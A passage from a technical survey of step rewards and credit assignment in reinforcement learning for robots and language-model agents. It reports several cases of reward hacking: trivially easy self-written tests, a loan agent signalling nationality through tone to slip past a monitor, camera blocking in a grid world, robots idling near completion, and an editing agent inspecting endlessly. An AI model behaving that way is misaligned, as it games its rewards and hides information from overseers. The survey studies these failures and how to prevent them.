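A simpler protection is to make step rewards depend on the result. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested this on an unusual agent, whose task is to judge which of two long answers is better. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. The right verdict is known from how the researchers made the data. A language model wrote one answer with a relevant document in front of it and the other without, and the first counts as better. Their reward is:

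$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{verdict}})\;\lambda\, R_{\text{tool}}$$

*R*<sub>verdict</sub> is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and *R*<sub>tool</sub> rewards choosing suitable search tools. The sign is 1 only if the verdict is right, so with λ = 0.5, choosing suitable tools adds at most 0.5 to the reward for a right verdict and nothing to the reward for a wrong one.

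Hu and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. When they rewarded only the verdict, the agent avoided searching, answered from memory and did noticeably worse. When they rewarded tool use regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much in both training and tests, though they show the excess only as a training curve and don't give its size. When the tool-use reward depended on the verdict, doubling λ made no statistically significant difference, so the condition seems to matter more than the exact amount of the reward.

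The gate's drawback is that a failed attempt earns nothing, however good its steps were. Early in training on long tasks, most GRPO groups may contain no successes, as the TRCA measurements showed. Many steps in those failed attempts still carry a useful signal, which the gate discards when the agent has little else to learn from. The gate therefore suits tasks in which the agent already succeeds fairly often and step rewards serve to improve how it does so.

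Giving step rewards only when an episode succeeds also requires a way to determine success. When only a person can judge that, training has to rely on a score model trained on human comparisons, and an agent that gets a high score for a failed episode receives the step rewards as well.

### Checking the steps behind a right answer

An outcome reward has a weakness too, because it rewards right answers reached by invalid steps, like those Uesato and colleagues found. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested whether checking the steps reduces this problem.

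They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams that show which quantity depends on which others. Because the diagram gives the correct value of every intermediate quantity, a program can check a solution line by line. No person or language model judges the steps. One reward mixes the two checks:

$$R = \alpha\, R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{steps}}$$

*R*<sub>steps</sub> is the share of intermediate quantities that the model derives correctly. A stricter reward gives credit for the answer only if every intermediate quantity is also correct. The models were trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested on harder ones with 15 to 20. Checking the steps as well as the answer raised the share of problems solved on the first try by 4 to 5%, and solutions had fewer structural errors, such as missing dependencies. Weighting the reward 20% on the answer and 80% on the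 steps gave the best balance, and the stricter reward also did well.

A solution counted as solved only if its steps were correct too, so the test measured much the same thing as the reward. The models were also tiny, with 100 million parameters, and the problems were artificial. The result still shows that step rewards don't have to encourage exploits. Two features of this reward help to explain why:

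- The program compares each quantity with its true value, so a plausible but wrong step earns nothing.
- The diagram fixes how many quantities count. Extra lines leave the score unchanged, whereas *ScalePRM*'s average let the agent choose the number of steps.

The same idea could keep the shopping agent from collecting rewards for repeated inspections, without a full diagram of the task. A checklist might give one reward for finding a coat of the right colour and another for confirming the size. Fifty inspections would then earn no more than the first one or two that completed the list. But unlike the arithmetic problems, the shopping task can be completed in ways the checklist's author didn't foresee.

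### Approving each step without looking at the result

The exploits described so far come from errors in the step rewards, but an agent can also use its early steps to corrupt the reward for later ones. Suppose the shopping agent first writes a list of what the customer wants, and the success check compares the purchase with that list. If the agent writes only "a coat", the list isn't false, but any coat will pass the check.

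Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a way of preventing this in research at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Their method trains each action only on its own reward, and makes up for the missing foresight by adding the approval of an overseer:

$$\text{ordinary:}\;\; \max_a\; r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{MONA:}\;\; \max_a\; r^{I}(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a)$$

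*r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent that writes a vague list therefore earns only the approval such a list deserves, and its easy success afterwards doesn't reinforce writing vague lists.

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks, using the same step rewards for both. In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Over ten runs, ordinary training led to tests that were correct but trivially easy. The code passed these tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned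 less measured reward, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

In the second task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second language model penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the agent's accuracy dropped sharply. The agent trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without using it.

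It is less clear that the agent was hiding nationality from the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still used tone. They suspect the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training.

The third task was a small grid world in which the agent pushes a box into a hole under a camera. The episode should end after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block it, but those trained one step at a time didn't. But when the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. No people gave ratings in these tests, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each.

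Training one step at a time also removes the incentive to repeat steps. The agent never maximises a sum, so it gains nothing from 51 sensible steps adding up to 51. This training also avoids the double counting that makes summed Q-values misleading. But the agent still follows the overseer's approval when that approval is wrong. If the overseer always rates another inspection slightly above buying, the agent will inspect forever. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single step, such as writing code that simply lists the expected test outputs.

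An agent trained this way also won't learn a good plan if its overseer can't recognise it as good. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

The most important result for step rewards comes from a version of the loan task that replaced the overseer's judgement with a measurement. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the result became the approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. Monte Carlo labels work the same way, so if the outcome score is wrong, they accurately reward the steps that exploit it. Redistribution has the same problem. A judge who predicts a step's usefulness without seeing the result is less accurate but doesn't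 pass on this error. The better choice depends on whether the outcome score or the judge is easier to fool.

### Correcting a reward with comparisons of whole episodes

People can often see from a complete episode that something has gone wrong, even when they couldn't have predicted the exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this to correct a reward function that someone has written by hand. The corrected reward for moving from state *s* to *s′* with action *a* is:

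$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction *g* is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. A rater then compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates earlier human decisions, and the method refits *g*. If the agent has found an exploit, the rater compares it with ordinary behaviour.

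As in any return decomposition, many corrections would explain the same answers. The method narrows them down with two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{ranked right}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[g(\tau^+)^2 + g(\tau^-)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{ranked wrong}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[g(\tau^+)^2\right]$$

*g*(τ) is the total correction over an episode, and τ⁺ is the episode the rater preferred. The λ₁ penalty discourages changing the reward where the hand-written version already ranked two episodes correctly. Where it ranked them wrongly, the λ₂ penalty discourages raising the preferred episode's score, so the correction mostly lowers the other episode's score. This assumes that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something too much. The penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still learn when the assumption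 is false.

Suppose the written reward is 1 per inspection, the agent produces the fifty inspections, and the reference policy produces episode A. The rater prefers A, although its written reward totals 2 and the other episode's totals 50. If the state includes the number of products already inspected, *g* can subtract 1.1 from the reward for every inspection after the second. The fifty-inspection episode's score then falls to −2.8, A's stays at 2, and the model predicts a 99% chance that the rater prefers A. If the state doesn't include that number, *g* has to lower the reward for every inspection equally, including the useful ones in A.

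The tests used four simulated tasks with 100 to 5,760 steps per episode and known exploits. In a traffic task, for example, the written reward was average speed, and the automated cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that no one could merge and slow them down. A program used the true reward to make all the comparisons, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model. Over three runs per task, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, by the end. After two rounds, it was ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from comparisons alone. It also worked with a random reference policy. Replacing the special loss with the ordinary comparison loss lowered the results and made them much less stable.

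The paper also proves that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free comparisons based on regret, but the simulated rater made errors and judged by total reward. Human raters might find some episodes hard to compare, since each episode in the insulin task consists of thousands of doses. In that task, training for longer on the final repaired reward eventually made the patient's results worse, so the comparisons may have to continue for as long as the agent keeps learning.

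## Evidence from robots

A robot arm that takes three minutes to fold a shirt, at 50 motor commands a second, executes about 9,000 commands. Someone watching can usually tell whether the shirt ended up folded, but not which commands mattered. Many robotics researchers now address this problem with *progress rewards*. A model takes the video so far and a description of the task, and estimates how much of the task is done.

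Estimating progress is harder than recognising success. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same image can mean different amounts of progress depending on the task and on what happened earlier. An open drawer may mean that the robot has just started or that it left the drawer open by mistake. They also warn that a reward can improve a robot's behaviour without tracking progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimate of progress can still be a poor reward.

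### Elapsed time as progress

Labelling every frame of thousands of videos by hand would take too long, so many systems estimate progress from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration with *T* frames, frame *t* gets a progress value of *t*/*T*. Applied to shopping episode A, this rule gives each of the four steps a quarter of the credit, so the unnecessary second inspection gets as much as the purchase. A model trained on many demonstrations partly corrects this, because it learns the average progress for each situation. But slow steps still get more credit than quick ones. For example, carrying a cup for eight seconds gets four times as much credit as the two-second grasp that determines whether the attempt succeeds.

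Demonstrations also show only success, so a model could learn that progress always rises. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. If the video reverses just after the robot grasps a cup, the robot appears to drop it. For a ten-frame video that reverses after frame 6, the progress targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and so on. The model also learns to give zero progress to a video that doesn't match its instruction.

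In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model correctly ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 new tasks. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewound videos and 0.56 without them. On eight new simulated tasks, robots trained with these rewards reached a typical success rate of 79%, about twice that of the next-best method. The success rate of robots rewarded only for success stayed near zero.

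The researchers then trained a real two-armed robot for about an hour on each of five tabletop tasks, such as folding a towel. Average success rose from 12% to 68%. A person watched every attempt, signalled success and reset the scene, so the robot didn't rely on the progress model alone.

### Robometer: adding comparisons to progress

Real failures are more varied than demonstrations played backwards. Laboratories record many of them, but it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt had made at each frame. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use comparisons to learn from these videos. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The training loss has three parts:

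$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

The progress loss uses elapsed time in demonstrations as the target for each frame. The preference loss trains the model to predict which of two videos shows a given instruction carried out better. The success loss trains it to detect when the task is complete.

A program assembles the pairs from existing data:

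- **Different outcomes:** a demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task. If both attempts have progress scores, the higher score wins.
- **Different tasks:** a video that matches the instruction beats one of another task, which gets a progress target of zero.
- **Rewound videos:** a normal video beats a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards.

Every video is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality. Human judgement enters the training through labels the datasets already had, rather than through new comparisons. These labels include the progress scores that people gave in RoboArena, a collection of robot trials.

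The comparisons also play a different role from those in Christiano and colleagues' method. There, the predicted preference depends on the sum of the step rewards, so every answer directly constrains that sum. Robometer predicts preferences through a separate output:

$$P(\text{first video is better}) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(f(h)\big)$$

Here *h* is the network's internal summary of both videos. The formula doesn't contain the frame scores, so it doesn't require the better video to have higher ones. The comparisons affect those scores only because both outputs share most of the network. They can help the network detect a dropped pen, but the scale for dividing credit among the frames comes from elapsed time instead.

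Even so, the comparisons helped a great deal. The table shows the results when Liang and colleagues removed parts of the training. "Ranking" is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. "Gap" is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts. The new scenes come from 976 trajectories that the researchers collected at three institutions.

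| Training | Ranking, simulation | Gap, simulation | Ranking, new scenes | Gap, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preference loss, no recorded failures | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preference loss and recorded failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Assuming no ties, the last column of rankings would mean that the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 66% to 82%. A common test, which checks whether scores rise steadily during successful videos, would not have shown this improvement, because all three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on it in the new scenes.

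RoboReward, an earlier model described below, scored 0.50 on ranking in the new scenes. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for more of its lead than its method does.

Liang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm, using each model's output to reward the robot and to decide when it had succeeded. People intervened only to reset the scene. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

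| Reward model | One-stage task | Two-stage task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

Training with RoboReward brought no improvement on the two-stage task. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. With 20 trials, Robometer's lead on the one-stage task could partly be chance, but its lead on the two-stage task is too large for that. These tests compare complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the preference loss. The researchers checked its effect on robot learning only in simulation, on two tasks, where the full model led to faster learning than the reduced versions.

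On long tasks, Robometer can miss an important event from much earlier because it receives only a sample of frames. It also receives no force data, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls.

### RoboReward: one score at the end

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a finished attempt from 1 to 5, without scoring the steps. Most of their videos showed successes, so they used other models to write new instructions that the same videos satisfied only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short and added RoboArena trials with human scores. Without the artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a human-checked test set.

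They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks of at most 70 steps, with a reward only at the end. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A person's verdict on each whole attempt worked best, so these short tasks didn't need step rewards. The accuracy of the verdict mattered more than whether rewards came at each step. Accuracy also mattered in simulation, where Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained with it.

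### Robots that stop just before the end

A progress estimate can reward a robot for its current level of progress or for changes in it. ReWiND rewards the level at every step, which creates an incentive to wait. A robot that held a cup just above a plate for 100 steps, at 90% progress, would collect 90 points. Putting the cup down ends the attempt, so it increases the total reward only if the success bonus is larger than the reward the robot would have collected by waiting.

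Rewarding changes seems safer, because waiting then earns nothing. But Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that discounting brings the problem back. If Φ is the estimated progress, the discounted sum of the changes is:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

The last term is a weighted average of future progress, so the robot does best by reaching a high level and staying there. Suppose its progress is 0.9 and it can try to push a plug into a socket. Success raises progress to 1, but a slip drops the plug on the floor and leaves progress at 0. Waiting is worth 0.9, so the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If only success counted, even a 10% chance would be better than waiting.

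The remedy is to add potential-based shaping, with estimated progress as the potential, to a reward for success. With γ = 0.99, waiting at an estimated progress of 0.9 then gives a shaping reward of −0.009 per step. On three real-robot tasks, the success rate averaged 85.0% with this shaping and 41.3% without it. Tan and colleagues report that without it, the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there, which is direct evidence of a real robot exploiting a progress reward.

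Reward shaping doesn't prevent a failed attempt from being counted as a success. In Robo-Dopamine, the robot receives the success reward when the model estimates at least 95% progress, so a state that only looks finished can earn it. As an optional safeguard, the system estimates progress once relative to the start and once relative to the goal. If the two estimates disagree strongly, the situation is probably unfamiliar to the model, and the system mostly keeps its previous estimate.

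Robo-Dopamine measures progress by subtask. People marked the frames that separate the subtasks in each demonstration, and every subtask gets an equal share of the progress, so a two-second grasp can count as much as an eight-second carry. The training data covers about 3,400 hours of video, and adapting the model to a new task takes one more human demonstration.

On eight real tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for robots rewarded only for success. The two groups used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. On ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but training with the progress reward took 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of its final level. The real robots made about 150 attempts in an hour of training, or one every 24 seconds, so these tasks were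 fairly short.

### Longer tasks: laundry, coffee and boxes

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained robots on much longer tasks. The time limits were 200 seconds for making an espresso, 500 for folding varied laundry and 600 for assembling a box. At 50 commands a second, the box task allows 30,000 commands.

People judged the quality of each attempt, and the researchers combined these judgements into a label of success or failure. Each step then costs 1 point, and a failure brings a large extra penalty. A *value function* learns to predict the return from each moment, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of *N* steps is:

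$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

If the model predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts 980, the advantage is −50 − 980 + 1,000 = −30. The robot took 50 steps to make 20 steps' worth of progress. If it had hovered in place, the advantage would have been −50. This method is close to RUDDER's, which rewards changes in a prediction. The robot method starts from human judgements of whole attempts, but not from comparisons.

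The robot learns to imitate all the recorded actions, each labelled as having a positive or negative advantage, and then acts with the label set to positive. Corrections by human operators are always labelled positive. Because the robot stays close to recorded behaviour instead of searching directly for the actions with the highest advantage, it should have less room to exploit errors in the value function, as with PAWS.

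Training on the robots' own attempts and human corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on the varied laundry and espresso tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a test without human corrections, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of training the robot, but all three used the same value function. The results therefore don't show how much the step-level credit contributed beyond the success labels.

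All five systems trained real robots, but with different supervision:

| System | Source of the scale within an attempt | Source of failures for training | Who judged success during robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Elapsed time | Rewound and mismatched videos | A person |
| Robometer | Elapsed time | Recorded failures, rewound and mismatched videos | The model |
| RoboReward | None, one score per attempt | Altered instructions, shortened videos, scored trials | The model |
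| Robo-Dopamine | Human-marked subtasks | Demonstration frames in reverse order | The model |
| π\*0.6 | Steps left until success | The robots' own attempts | People |

### Human comparisons in simulation

In these hardware experiments, people supplied demonstrations, subtask boundaries, success labels and corrections. Studies that collect new human comparisons have often used simulated robots, as Christiano and colleagues did.

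*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made that approach more efficient in two ways. First, the agent explores before anyone compares its behaviour. It is rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show more than random movement. Second, the agent keeps all its past experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, which wastes much of the agent's experience.

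PEBBLE learned simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues also used live human feedback to teach behaviours that are hard to describe with a formula. They report that this feedback prevented the reward exploitation they saw with a hand-written reward. But PEBBLE still fits step rewards to the totals of short clips, so it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most later methods keep the same framework and mainly reduce the number of comparisons or improve the agent's learning.

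Their own method, Soft-TAC, changes the loss. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the predicted returns of two trajectories, and *y* is 1 when the rater prefers the first and −1 otherwise, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\right]$$

Soft-TAC's loss can't exceed 2, which limits the damage from a rater's mistake. If the model predicts a 10-point lead for the trajectory the rater rejected, the usual Bradley–Terry loss is about 10. In three simple simulated environments, Soft-TAC matched or beat the Bradley–Terry loss.

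Muslimani and colleagues also used human comparisons to check hand-written rewards. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the lander's reward function, and six saw a score for how well it agreed with those comparisons. The rewards from those six led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that comparisons can help people find a bad reward before they train an agent on it.

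### Asking raters for reasons

For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of routes a simulated vehicle took around obstacles. Both routes in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. Raters chose the better route and selected reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

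The reward model predicts both the choice and the reasons. Because many different step rewards can fit the same choices, the researchers also tested a smoothing penalty on large rewards and sudden changes between steps. The vehicle trained on the learned reward plus an ordinary task reward. Three people then compared the resulting routes without knowing which method produced them. The table shows the results with the larger of two weights on the learned reward.

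| Training of the reward model | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped when the model otherwise learned only from choices, but smoothing helped more and required no extra work from the raters. Combining the two, with the smaller weight, gave the highest success rate, 78.3% compared with 75.0% for smoothing alone. The annotators liked the combination about as much as smoothing alone.

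Nayak and colleagues attach each reason to a whole clip, so the model can learn from "safe clearance" that distance from obstacles mattered, but not at which step the vehicle made the right turn.

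## Evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents leave a readable record of their reasoning and actions, so another model can grade each step. This is much harder with a robot's motor commands. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested whether training with such grades improves on outcome-only training, using tasks of very different lengths.

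### Editing film trailers

The researchers cut the released trailers of 49 films into short stretches and built four types of task from them:

| Task | What the agent does | Average turns before training | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the right shots from 21 to 36 candidates | 22 | Program |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | 15 | Program |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 22 | Program and model judge |
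| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, and renders the video | 87 | Model judge |

The program compares the agent's work with the real trailer. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rates the edited video against a list of criteria. No person rated any of the results.

Every version of the agent started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks. The test used 81 tasks from six other films, with four attempts at each. One version used GRPO with only the final score. Two others added step rewards from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which marked each turn +1, 0 or −1 three times. If *r* is a turn's average mark, the advantage of turn *t* in attempt *i* is:

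$$\mathrm{Adv}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_t(r)}{\mathrm{std}_t(r)}$$

The second part compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other attempts at the task. One version kept the weight λ at 0.5 throughout. The other kept it at 0.5 until update 20, lowered it to 0 by update 30, and then trained on outcomes alone. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

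| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Step rewards, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Step rewards, decaying weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

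The agent trained with fixed-weight step rewards scored lower than the outcome-only agent on every task type except Fine Cut, and lower than the untrained model on Content Selection. The agent trained with a decaying weight had the best overall score, but most of its lead came from Fine Cut, where it scored 45% higher than the outcome-only agent. These two agents scored about the same on the three shorter task types.

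### Inspecting instead of finishing

With the fixed weight, the agent's step rewards kept rising while its final scores fell after about update 30. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and often gathered evidence until it ran out of turns or context without delivering anything.

The marking rules may explain why, since a turn earned +1 for new, relevant information and 0 for routine file operations. Suppose that at turn 30, four of eight attempts look at another frame of film and earn +1, and the other four write their answer to a file and earn 0. With λ at 0.5, the step part of the advantage is +0.47 for looking and −0.47 for writing. A good final score can outweigh the penalty for writing, but among attempts with equally good final scores, looking still gets more credit.

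The judge could give −1 for repetition only when the agent ran exactly the same command and got matching output on three turns in a row, so the rule did not cover an agent that looked at a slightly different frame each time.

Each turn's mark affects only that turn, so this exploit doesn't depend on adding up rewards. It works as long as another inspection always scores better than finishing, as with a mistaken overseer in MONA.

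Lowering the weight to 0 removed this pressure before it did much damage, and the agent kept some of its learned habits. It viewed 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 after outcome-only training, and its reasoning was longer.

### Why the longest task gained most

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long episodes contain a more even mixture of good and bad turns. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark the untrained model's turns and measured the mixture in each episode as follows, where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad turns:

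$$\text{mixing} = \frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

The measure is 0 if all the marked turns in an episode are of one kind, good or bad, and 1 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.65 on Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the other, shorter types. Half of this number is the share of marked turns in the minority, which is about a third on Fine Cut and 15% to 20% on the other types. GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same advantage, so even if that advantage is right for the majority, it pushes the minority in the wrong direction.

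The experiment can't show that length or mixing caused the gain, although this explanation is plausible. Fine Cut also had the lowest starting score and was the only type that depended entirely on a model judge. The same model counted the good and bad turns and supplied the step rewards. A different Gemini model produced the final scores, but the two models may share some preferences.

Each version also had only one training run. The researchers chose when to lower the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run fail, and they started the decaying-weight run from the fixed-weight run's state at update 20. Four attempts per test task make the scores more precise, but they don't show how much the scores would differ in a second training run.

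The experiment also tried even finer credit, for individual tokens. A frozen copy of the original model received information hidden from the agent, and the agent was trained to match the copy's probabilities for each token. When the copy received the correct answer, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as without training. When it received another model's suggestion for the next action, the score fell to 0.044, and the agent's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59. These versions made one attempt per task in each update, while the others made eight, so the granularity of the credit isn't the only difference. Still, the result shows that a denser signal can be useless or harmful.

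### The process reward hidden in GRPO

Outcome-only training was hard to beat on the shorter tasks, perhaps because GRPO already rewards individual steps implicitly. Zhao and colleagues cite *GRPO Is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025), which proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with outcome rewards contains a Monte Carlo process reward.

In the shopping example, suppose eight attempts begin with the same search. Four then inspect a product, and three of those succeed. The other four buy at once, and one succeeds. Each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The search gets four of each, so its average is zero. Inspecting gets +1 three times and −1 once, for an average of +0.5, while buying at once averages −0.5. The update therefore favours inspecting, as it would if each action's step reward were its success rate in these attempts.

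The averaging works only while attempts share the same text. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, its later steps all get the same number. The shared beginning may include the most important decision in a six-step shopping episode, but it covers very little of an 87-turn editing task.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

*GiGPO*, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this comparison to attempts that reach the same state by different routes. Two shopping agents may both be looking at the same results page, although one of them has already opened a pair of shoes and gone back. GiGPO finds such repeated states and compares what happened after each visit. If an attempt with outcome *R* ends at step *T*, its discounted return from step *t* is *G* = γ<sup>*T*−*t*</sup>*R*, and the advantage is:

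$$\mathrm{Adv}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} + \omega\,\frac{G_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_{s}(G)}{\mathrm{std}_{s}(G)}$$

The second mean and standard deviation cover all visits to the state *s*, and ω sets the weight of the comparison. The reward comes only from a success check, not from a judge or a learned reward, so the agent can't earn credit with steps that merely look sensible, although it can still exploit a faulty check.

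GiGPO's weakness is that its advantages are noisy, because each visit to a state contributes only one result. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to buy a meat snack in a particular flavour. Both clicked on the right flavour on the same page and succeeded, one in 8 steps and the other in 23. Because of discounting, GiGPO gave the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In another task, the agent had to cool a pot but washed it instead in four attempts. One of them succeeded anyway, so washing the pot got an advantage of 4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in the other three.

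AdaStep gives these comparisons less weight where luck dominates. It asks how much of the variation in returns from a state comes from the choice of action and how much comes from what happens later:

$$w(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a\left[Q(s,a)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_a\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_a\left[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s,a)\right]}$$

After the search in the shopping example, the agent is equally likely to inspect, which succeeds 80% of the time, or buy at once, which succeeds 20% of the time. Without discounting, the Q-values have a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, and the results of each action have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. If the success rates were 55% and 45%, the weight would be only 0.01, because it would be hard to distinguish the two actions from a handful of attempts.

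In the snack example, this changes the two advantages to 1.07 and 0.35, so the correct click now gets positive credit both times. But estimating the weight requires at least two different actions in a state and at least two results for each. In states with less data, AdaStep uses a weight of 1, which applies no correction. Of the three defaults Wang and colleagues tried, this one worked best.

### When states stop repeating

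ALFWorld and WebShop suit these methods because rooms and web pages have fixed descriptions that a program can match exactly. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens as matching gets harder. The method merges steps from different attempts if the recent history, the action and the resulting state all match. It gives merged steps the average of their GRPO advantages and leaves the other steps unchanged. In the shopping example, the shared search gets an advantage of 0 instead of +1 in one attempt and −1 in the other.

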